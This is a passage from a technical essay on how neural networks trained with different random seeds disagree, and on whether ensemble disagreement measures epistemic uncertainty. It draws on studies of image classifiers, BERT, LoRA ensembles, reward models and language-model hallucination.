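Jordan qualifies the claim that variation between training runs is harmless. After training 1,000 networks on ImageNet, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of their accuracy on unlimited data was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object, a variance 58 times as large. Networks that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet, so the differences did not reflect general quality.

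D'Amour and colleagues attribute such differences to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on other data. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with an infection rate β per day and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that rate, not β or D separately.

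The growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early case counts, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 4.5% at the peak of the second. The forecast a fitting procedure returns depends on its starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 and 30 BiT image classifiers. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses. The altered images are ImageNet photographs with the strongest setting of each distortion.

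| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

Accuracy on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs, so the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart, although their accuracies on ordinary images were nearly identical. A run's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on distorted ones. The spread between runs was also not always larger where accuracy was lower. ResNet-50 was less accurate on blurred images than on pixelated ones, but its accuracy on blurred images varied less from run to run.

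Training runs can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many individual images. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy was only 0.2 points, but two runs gave different labels for half the images. On ImageNet photographs from the same classes, they disagreed on 24.5%. BiT's larger network and far larger training set reduced the disagreement to 25.3% on ObjectNet and 9.4% on the ImageNet photographs.

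The evidence from medical images is similar but weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. The networks' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two networks had nearly identical calibration curves for each familiar camera but markedly different curves for the new one. At least one of the two must have been miscalibrated on the new camera, since two calibrated networks would have the same curve.

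D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. This is closer to the mole on the foot, because some skin types were rare within the ordinary data. Accuracy varied more between runs for two of the types. For one, the extra variation was consistent with chance (p = 0.29), and for the other it was probably systematic (p = 0.03). They call this analysis exploratory. They had only 109 test images of the rarest type they tested, too few to measure its variation reliably.

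### A hundred runs of one language model

McCoy and colleagues give the clearest example of training runs that perform alike on ordinary tests but differ on unusual ones. In many MNLI pairs where the second sentence reuses the words of the first, the first implies the second. A model can therefore do well by answering "implied" whenever the words overlap. This rule fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", but MNLI has few such pairs to correct it.

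All 100 runs began with the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small final layer. McCoy and colleagues tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose such rules. In each of the HANS categories below, the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second.

| Sentence pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
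|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Misleading conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive misread as active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The same training procedure produced some models that never detected a swapped subject and object and others that detected it two times out of three, even though the runs shared almost all their starting weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that models relying on word overlap and models using grammar occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space, so small final adjustments would not turn one kind into the other.

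D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pre-training. They pre-trained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS depended on the random seeds for both pre-training and fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.07, so choosing the best run on MNLI would not have found the most accurate run on HANS.

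In the last row of the table, by contrast, the runs agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. Given "the senators were helped by the managers", nearly every run concluded that the senators helped the managers. On inputs that the training data cover poorly, runs can therefore disagree widely or make the same mistake, depending on whether the training procedure favours one rule.

### From disagreement to overconfidence

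These disagreement rates alone are not evidence of overconfidence. If each ResNet-50 network had assigned its answers on ObjectNet a probability of 26%, the networks' average confidence would have matched their accuracy, even though they disagreed on half the images.

Disagreement does limit how accurate the runs can be, even without any labels. This follows from the earlier point that their average accuracy on an input cannot exceed the largest vote share, max_c q_c. Since (max_c q_c)² is at most Σ_c q_c², which is the probability that two runs agree, averaging over all inputs gives

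average accuracy ≤ √(1 − disagreement rate)

For ResNet-50, the limit on accuracy is 92% on ImageNet and 70% on ObjectNet. If the networks' average confidence on ObjectNet were above 70%, they would be overconfident. Their actual accuracy on ObjectNet was 26%, far below the limit.

In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the accuracies alone show that runs were overconfident. With three possible answers, the top answer always has a probability of at least one third. No run was right on more than 4% of the misread passives, so every run was overconfident on them by at least 29 percentage points, and the runs hardly disagreed. The runs that got every sentence with a swapped subject and object wrong were overconfident by at least 33 points, but other runs disagreed with them on those sentences.

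Measuring overconfidence more exactly requires both predicted probabilities and labels for the shifted data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used both in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* to compare, on a large scale, how existing methods affect accuracy and calibration under shift. Fort and colleagues summarise the results as showing that ensembles tended to be more accurate and give better uncertainty estimates than approximate Bayesian networks, particularly on shifted data. They attribute this to the greater differences between separate runs.

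## Does the same thing happen in large language models?

A large language model is also a classifier. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns with the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier, so training only weakly constrains its output on inputs unlike the training text.

A large language model's training text may run to hundreds of billions of tokens and still cover many things thinly. Most words are rare, and so are most facts about individual people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Einstein's birthday, which appears many times, with birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. Languages such as Greek have far less digital text than English, and some tasks, such as logic puzzles in Greek, hardly occur.

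### Rare words across training runs

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pre-training runs for each of five sizes of small language model, from 14 to 410 million weights. It reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined five of the ten runs at each size more closely. For 4,662 tokens of held-out text, they compared the probabilities that different runs gave to the whole vocabulary. They measured the difference between two runs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

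KL(p‖p′) = Σ_s p(s) ln [p(s)/p′(s)]

where p(s) and p′(s) are the two runs' probabilities for token s. The divergence is zero when the runs agree exactly. For the two mole networks, which gave malignant 0.97 and 0.03, it is 3.27.

The average divergence between runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Give all tokens nearly equal probability |
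| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learn how common each token is, ignoring context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Make better use of earlier text |

The models' loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs became better predictors while growing less alike. Thin coverage would produce this pattern. A large text shows clearly how common each token is, so runs that ignore context agree. Any particular context appears much less often, so the runs start to differ when they begin using context.

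How closely the runs agreed after training depended strongly on how common the next token was. They ended close together when it was frequent, but further apart than before training when it was rare. The runs agreed before training because an untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability. By the end, the runs had moved away from those equal probabilities in different directions where the next token was rare.

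Function words such as "the" also converged more than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the 410-million-weight models, the runs were no closer on nouns at the end of training than at the start. Nouns tend to be rarer than function words, but a regression that included both frequency and word type supported the main results. The divergence for individual tokens ranged from about 0.01 to 2.87 and was typically near 0.41.

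Runs of the larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a grammar test, and the later phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT. But their largest model is tiny by current standards, and 4,662 tokens of English text include few examples of any one rare word. High divergence between runs also doesn't prove that a model is overconfident.

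### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training, so researchers repeat it more often. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They measured how much accuracy varied between runs and how often pairs of runs gave the same answer. The table shows four of the tasks, each with two possible answers. The last column is calculated from their figures.

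| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Two runs disagree | Both runs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 94.5% | 0.2 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 32.4% | 10.6% |

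On BoolQ, the runs had nearly identical accuracies, but two runs gave opposite answers to about one question in 19. Both runs were wrong more than twice as often as they disagreed, and comparing seeds would not reveal those shared errors. Tasks with more training examples tended to produce more agreement, but the correlation was only 0.41.

The same sensitivity appears in much newer models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned recent models with 21 to 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed:

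| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The gap of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. All three runs reasoned in Greek, which the training examples demonstrated most consistently, so the seed had little effect on that behaviour. The weak run probably scored lower partly because it failed to follow the requested format. The experiment has no English counterpart, so it can't establish how much of the variation comes from the language.

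*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also found that scores varied more on an unusual test than on a standard one. Across three fine-tuning seeds, scores for human-like cognitive biases varied somewhat more than scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For some biases, one seed produced a score near zero and another produced a much higher one.

### One adapter or several

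Fine-tuning every weight of a large model several times means storing several full copies. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing each pre-trained weight matrix W and learning a small correction to it:

W′ = W + αBA

Here α is a fixed number, B has r columns and A has r rows. A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 has about 26 million weights, but with r = 8 the two small matrices together have only about 82,000. The corrections for a whole model are together called an adapter. Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and every run begins with exactly the pre-trained model's predictions.

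Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, built ensembles from LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion weights, by training several adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Each adapter takes up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the full model. Given only three worked examples, the pre-trained model was well calibrated on commonsense questions but often wrong. Adding one adapter made it more accurate but overconfident in its wrong answers. Averaging the predictions from five adapters usually improved both accuracy and calibration, but some overconfidence remained.

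The ensembles' results also put a lower limit on their confidence in wrong answers. If all of the calibration error comes from overconfidence, mean confidence equals accuracy plus that error. Confidence in correct answers can't exceed 100%, so the mean confidence in wrong answers is at least

calibration error / (1 − accuracy)

| Questions | Training examples | Accuracy of five adapters | Calibration error | Mean confidence in wrong answers, at least |
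|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 | 35% |
| Harder school science | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 | 61% |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 | 70% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 411 | 41% | 0.40 | 68% |

Averaging the adapters' predictions cannot make the ensemble more confident than the adapters are on average. Single adapters were therefore, on average, at least as confident as the ensemble on the questions the ensemble got wrong, although some of them may have chosen the right answer. The calibration error was largest on the two subjects with the fewest training examples, but these subjects may also be harder, so the number of examples may not be the only cause.

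On several tasks, the loss on new questions grew very large during training because the models gave correct answers extremely low probabilities. Ensembling alone did not prevent this, but strong weight decay on B did. Shrinking B to zero restores the pre-trained model that all the adapters share, so weight decay pulls the predictions back towards that model's.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, compared one LoRA adapter with five on Mistral-7b. On commonsense questions, single adapters became more confident in wrong answers as training went on, but they made different predictions, so averaging their predictions kept the loss much lower. On the two MMLU subjects, averaging made no significant difference. They attribute this to the small training sets, which the adapters overfitted before learning much that helped with new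 questions.

The adapters did not always disagree more about unfamiliar kinds of questions, either. Adapters trained on MMLU science and mathematics questions disagreed more about new questions from those subjects than about social science or commonsense questions, which were not in their fine-tuning data.

### What a shared pre-trained model hides

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pre-trained model. On questions unrelated to the fine-tuning examples, they tend to keep that model's answer, including any part of it that depended on the pre-training seed. The variance of a logit f across complete training runs has two parts:

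Var(f) = Var(mean of f for each pre-training run) + mean of (variance of f within each pre-training run)

Repeating only the fine-tuning measures the variance within one pre-training run. Suppose different pre-training runs give "yes" a logit of 2 or −2 with equal probability, and fine-tuning adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. If the pre-trained model has a logit of 2, all its fine-tuned copies give "yes" a probability of 87% to 89%, even though half of all complete training runs would give "no" that probability. The logit's variance is 0.01 among these copies but 4.01 across complete training runs.

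In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much the pre-training seed matters for reward models. A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use those scores to train a language model or filter its answers. The researchers pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes up to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

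The training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the preference data cannot determine that number, just as photographs without ridged skin cannot determine the second weight in the linear example. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the scores towards zero so they could combine scores from different models.

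On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of 16 new answers. At every model size, two models with different pre-training seeds chose different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful replies. Some of those answers may have been almost equally good, so a different choice isn't always a serious disagreement.

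The result is clearer when other reward models score the answers that one reward model rated highest. Models with the same pre-training as the first gave those answers higher scores than models with different pre-training did, and this gap did not disappear in larger models. Reward models from one pre-training run therefore tend to share that run's errors.

Ensembles with different pre-training seeds also selected better summaries, as judged by a large separate reward model. Summaries selected using a single reward model beat ordinary ones in 85.3% of comparisons. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with one that varied the pre-training seed.

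Even reward models from different pre-training runs shared some errors. In the preference data on helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After a language model was trained to score highly with the ensemble, about half of its replies were lists. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had pushed the replies into a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

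### Many samples from one model

A user can ask a language model the same question many times and see whether the answers vary. Each answer is a random draw from the probabilities, p(y|x,θ), that one set of weights θ produces. More draws give a better estimate of those probabilities but no information about the probabilities that other plausible weights would give.

If each of the two mole networks drew its answers at random from its predicted probabilities, about 970 of a thousand answers from one would be "malignant", and about 970 of a thousand from the other would be "benign". Neither set alone would show that the networks disagree, because sampling one network repeatedly estimates only the entropy of its prediction, not the mutual information.

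Dividing the logits by a higher temperature makes the answers more varied but doesn't solve the problem of overconfidence where training data are thin. A temperature of 2 reduces a probability of 97% to 85%, whether thousands of training examples support the answer or none do.

Sampling several answers can still reveal uncertainty in a model's probabilities. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion weights, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each date looked definite on its own, but the variation among them was a useful warning.

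Variation among a model's answers to the same question gives no warning of an error when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied such cases by comparing five models of 7 to 9 billion weights from different developers. They measured how similar each model's answers were to one another and to the other models' answers. Among the 5% of responses that varied least within one model, wrong answers differed from the other models' answers significantly more than correct ones did.

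They then compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five models. They measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Comparing across models raised this figure by 15 percentage points on questions that require combining several facts. On short factual questions, other models' answers raised it from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

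The method works less well when a question has many good answers. Different models may write different but equally valid summaries, which makes their uncertainty look too high. The method can also underestimate uncertainty when models trained on similar text share an error.

*CLAIM* (2026) reports a related comparison between two ways of flagging questions that need clarification, sampling one model repeatedly and taking one answer from each of several models. In one collection, 88% of questions needed clarification. Repeated sampling flagged 34%, and using several models flagged 73%. In the other two collections, repeated sampling again flagged too few questions, but using several models flagged too many. These rates alone don't show whether either method flagged the right questions.

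Models from different developers differ in their training text and design as well as their random seeds. Disagreement between them can reveal an unreliable answer, but it doesn't measure how often two runs of the same training procedure would disagree.

### Facts that appear once

If a fact follows no pattern, a model can't work it out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) links how often a model gets such facts wrong to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

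The facts that appear only once are used to estimate how much is missing from the training data, and they need not be the ones the model gets wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text will probably be new. The training data contain no information about those new birthdays, so any definite answer is a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

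For N training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples whose fact appears once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the limit is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The "20%" is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

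*Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier version is limited too, because its bound guarantees nothing once the training text is too large relative to the number of statements it leaves out. Neither version shows that every system must make errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes none, but it does not reproduce the probabilities in its training text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explains that good calibration on rare facts can require giving some probability to unseen statements, which may be false.

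This argument differs from dependence on the seed. It holds for any training algorithm and any random start, and it doesn't predict whether two runs will choose the same wrong answer. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and every date is equally likely. Models could respond in several ways:

| Prediction | Confidence | Chance that the answer is right | Do runs differ? |
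|---|---|---|---|
| Every date gets the same probability | 0.3% | 0.3% | No |
| Each run gives 97% to its own random date | 97% | 0.3% | Almost always |
| Every run gives 97% to 1 January | 97% | 0.3% | No |

All three cases have the same error rate. The answer depends on the seed only when each run picks its own date, and a model that gives every date the same probability isn't overconfident. Missing facts therefore explain why a model that answers must make mistakes, but not why it would be confident in them.

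Training after pre-training may add overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but not after reinforcement learning. They argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing. Of the ten they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives at most partial credit.

Under such scoring, a model maximises its expected score by always giving its most probable answer, even if another answer is almost as probable. Training for a high score could therefore raise the probability of one date from slightly above the others to nearly 1. If the pre-training seed determined which date was slightly more probable, different complete runs would become confident in different dates. This is a plausible link between the two problems, but none of these studies tested it.

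### The models that developers rarely train twice

Pre-training a leading model costs so much that developers rarely repeat it to compare seeds. In the largest repeated pre-training among these studies, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion weights on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On a programming test with only 164 problems, the average was 11.9% and the standard deviation 1.1 points.

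Two other studies found that the spread between runs depended on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs, even when the data order was fixed, though HellaSwag accuracy was again fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average scores of three runs varied by 0.5 points, while their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

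| Study | Size (weights) | Pre-training runs per size | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehlauer and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 5 | Next-token probabilities |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 220 million to 3 billion | 5 | Reward scores after fine-tuning |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 8 | Benchmark scores |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 billion | 3 | Benchmark scores |
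| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Benchmark scores |

Runs with similar benchmark scores can still give different answers, as the BoolQ runs did, so the results for the larger models don't establish how far those runs agree on individual questions. The evidence on the effect of size is also mixed. Among the small Pythia models, larger ones agreed more, at least on average over ordinary text. But the reward models' preference for answers chosen by a model with the same pre-training persisted from 220 million to 3 billion weights, and those answers were less typical of the training data.

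No one appears to have published a comparison of complete training runs for the largest current models, from random starting weights through pre-training and all later stages. It is therefore unknown how often two models from separate runs would give different answers about a person mentioned once in the training data, or to a logic puzzle in a small language, and how confident each model would be.

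## Does disagreement between runs measure what is unknown?

A developer who trains a network several times might use disagreement between the runs to measure what is unknown, collecting more data where they differ and trusting the answer where they agree. In theory, the mutual information defined in the first section measures this, but an ensemble estimates it from a few training runs instead of all the plausible weights. The estimate is reliable only if networks trained from different seeds differ in the same way as the plausible explanations of the data.

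### Reweighted data and random seeds

The most favourable case comes from *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025), which uses a bootstrap, a standard statistical method for measuring how much a result depends on the particular data. In their version, they give each training example a random weight, with an average of 1, and train a network on the weighted loss, so an example with a weight of 3 counts three times and one with a weight near 0 hardly counts. They train more networks this way, drawing new example weights for each, and use the mutual information across the networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

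If only one training photograph shows the sole of a foot, the total weight given to photographs of soles typically varies by about 100% between repeats. With 1,000 such photographs it varies by about 3%, so the predictions for soles are much more stable.

Jain and Bates prove that this estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. For two classes, both approach

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

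where p is the true probability of one class. The variance shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. A standard deviation of 0.05 in the prediction amounts to 0.005 nats if p is 0.5, but 0.026 nats if p is 0.95, so the same spread counts for more where the true answer is nearly certain.

The proof assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly, that only one set does, and that training finds the best weights for every reweighted dataset. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

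The bootstrap estimate splits into two parts. The training part is the mutual information between networks that share a reweighted dataset and differ only in their seeds, averaged over the datasets. The resampling part is what remains after averaging over the seeds for each dataset, so it comes from the data alone. An ordinary ensemble measures the training part, but with the original data instead of reweighted datasets.

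To compare the parts, Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25 networks. For ImageNet, they replaced each 25 with 10.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part, relative to training part | Ordinary ensemble, relative to training part | Rank correlation between ensemble and training part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 11% | 98% | 0.94 |
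| ImageNet, at reduced resolution | 1.28 million | 30% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Benign and malignant skin lesions (ISIC) | 900 | 66% | 84% | 0.95 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 37% | 88% | 0.97 |

On these figures, the training part makes up about 60% to 90% of the bootstrap estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that an ordinary ensemble captures most of the epistemic uncertainty.

### What the proof supports

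The high correlations are between two measures of how much the seed matters. These measures would agree even if neither were related to what the data leave undetermined, so the correlations don't show that disagreement within an ensemble measures what is unknown.

The proof doesn't fill this gap. It assumes that only one set of weights is best and that training always finds it. Under those assumptions, the seed makes almost no difference, and the training part becomes negligible compared with the resampling part as the data grow. In the experiments, however, the training part was larger on all four tasks. The proof therefore supports the smaller part of the estimate and gives no reason to count variation between seeds as ignorance.

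The percentages also depend on the kind of bootstrap. The classic version draws whole examples with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time. Using it raised the resampling part from 11% to 24% of the training part on CIFAR-10 and from 37% to 47% on AG News, but lowered it from 66% to 61% on ISIC.

The assumption that enough data will determine a network's weights can fail, but this matters less than it seems because different weights can compute the same function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that the assumption fails when a network has more hidden units than it needs. Suppose the true function is max(0, x), which one hidden unit can compute with an input weight and an output weight of 1. Two units can also compute it, one with both weights equal to √0.3 and the other with both equal to √0.7, because their outputs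 add up to 0.3 max(0, x) + 0.7 max(0, x) = max(0, x). The sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so weight decay doesn't favour either arrangement.

Rügamer sampled from the posterior over the weights of small networks, using up to 16,384 training examples. As the data grew, the spread in predictions shrank towards zero, but the spread in weights did not. The remaining uncertainty about the weights is not a problem for anyone who measures disagreement in predictions.

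Changing the second weight in the linear example does change the function, because it changes the score at (0,3). Rügamer's result applies when the data determine the whole function, but they don't determine it in a region without examples.

### A larger ensemble or more data?

Since the training part was larger on every task, Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Averaging more networks makes the prediction depend less on the seed. The average of M runs has 1/M of the variance of a single run, so two ensembles of 100 networks will give nearly the same prediction.

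That prediction can still be uninformative, like the average of 50% at (0,3) in the linear example. A few labelled photographs of ridged skin would move the second weight in every run. They would reduce the disagreement between seeds as well as the error, so more data doesn't only help with the resampling part.

The resampling part estimates how much predictions would change with a different dataset of the same size from the same source, not how much a larger dataset would help. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 2,500 and 12,500 images, the resampling part was 21% and 22% of the training part, compared with 11% for the full 50,000. These are ratios, so both parts could have shrunk as the data grew.

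Their accuracy figures support the suggestion on only some tasks. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 89%, and averaging ten raised it on ImageNet from 55% to 59%. Accuracy on AG News stayed at 94%, and the score for ranking malignant skin lesions above benign ones stayed at 0.81. A developer would most want the suggestion to work on the skin lesion task, because it had by far the fewest training examples and the largest resampling part.

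In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained ensembles of ten networks to fit a known curve from noisy points. Increasing the training set from 100 to 500 points reduced the ensemble's bias, its systematic deviation from the true curve, from 0.147 to 0.100. Adding networks to an ensemble doesn't reduce its bias, because every new network has the same bias on average.

So a larger ensemble is a reasonable choice when seeds cause most of the errors on familiar inputs, as on CIFAR-10. The experiments give no reason to prefer one where training data are thin, because all the test inputs came from the same source as the training data.

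### When more of the same data never helps

Reweighting has no effect on a region with no examples, because a reweighted dataset contains only inputs from the original. Young illustrates this with a simple case that has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data lie at input 0, where each label is a fair coin flip. The label at input 1 is fixed by a single earlier toss of another coin, whose result is never shown.

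The labels at input 0 carry no information about the unseen coin. After ten or ten million of them, the best prediction at input 1 is still 50%, and the mutual information between the coin and the label there is still ln 2, or 0.693 nats. One label from input 1 reveals the coin and reduces the uncertainty to zero.

This contradicts a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Under the standard measure, all the uncertainty at input 1 is epistemic, but no amount of training data removes any of it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

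Real collections often contain a few examples from the second region. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows the sole of a foot, and one labelled photograph of a sole would settle the question. After n random photographs, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.693 × 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.63 nats for n = 100, 0.25 for n = 1,000 and 0.005 for n = 5,000. Deliberately photographing and labelling one sole would reduce it to zero.

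If the label at input 1 matches the coin only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.368 nats, the same as for the two models in the first section that gave 0.9 and 0.1. On average, one label from input 1 reduces it to 0.146 nats, and a second reduces it to 0.083.

Adding data in a familiar range can even increase epistemic uncertainty outside it. In another of Young's constructions, two candidate explanations of the data agree between −3 and 3 and differ outside that range. Increasing the number of examples inside the range from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty at 4 from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The new examples gave no evidence about which explanation was true, but they made the prediction under each one more precise, so the two predictions overlapped less.

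So a system that responds to disagreement between runs by collecting more examples from the usual source can spend its whole budget without reducing this part of the uncertainty.

### Networks that learn to hedge

Networks can also agree almost perfectly while this uncertainty remains. Young shows this with the 90% version of the coin example, using small networks trained on a stream of separate tasks, each with its own unseen coin. The network receives 12 labels from input 0, which are irrelevant to the label it has to predict at input 1.

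Half the coins land each way, so the cross-entropy is lowest when the network always answers 50%. Young measured the mutual information between the predictions of networks trained in ensembles of eight. It was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The early figure reflected the random starting weights and had nothing to do with the coin.

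The networks have learned to predict with 50% confidence, which is correct because they are right half the time, so their agreement is not overconfidence. Their total uncertainty of 0.693 nats is also correct, but the ensemble calculation divides it wrongly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The true aleatoric part is 0.325 nats and the true epistemic part is 0.368, whereas the calculation counts almost all of the 0.693 as aleatoric. A user would conclude that more data could not help, although a single label from input 1 would remove 60% of the epistemic part.

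In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly, half the members would predict 90% and the other half 10%. Training removes that spread because it penalises any prediction other than 50%.

Young's theorem generalises this result. It applies when the loss has a single best predictor, the network can represent that predictor, and training reaches it from any seed. Disagreement between runs then falls to zero, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty is. These conditions hold for networks trained across many tasks, including "prior-fitted" networks, which learn from artificial datasets, and models that infer a new task from examples in their input.

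The theorem doesn't cover the two mole networks, because they learned from one fixed dataset that barely constrained their answers about soles. In that setting, the scale of the starting weights controls how much the networks disagree, as Young's linear formula showed, and the disagreement can be far above or far below the true uncertainty. Young expects most practical ensembles to fall between the two settings.

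### Errors that every run makes

Disagreement also leaves out errors that all runs share. For a prediction of a number, the expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Comparing runs can reveal the variance, which is the spread of predictions across training runs and datasets, but not the bias, which is the gap between the average prediction and the truth.

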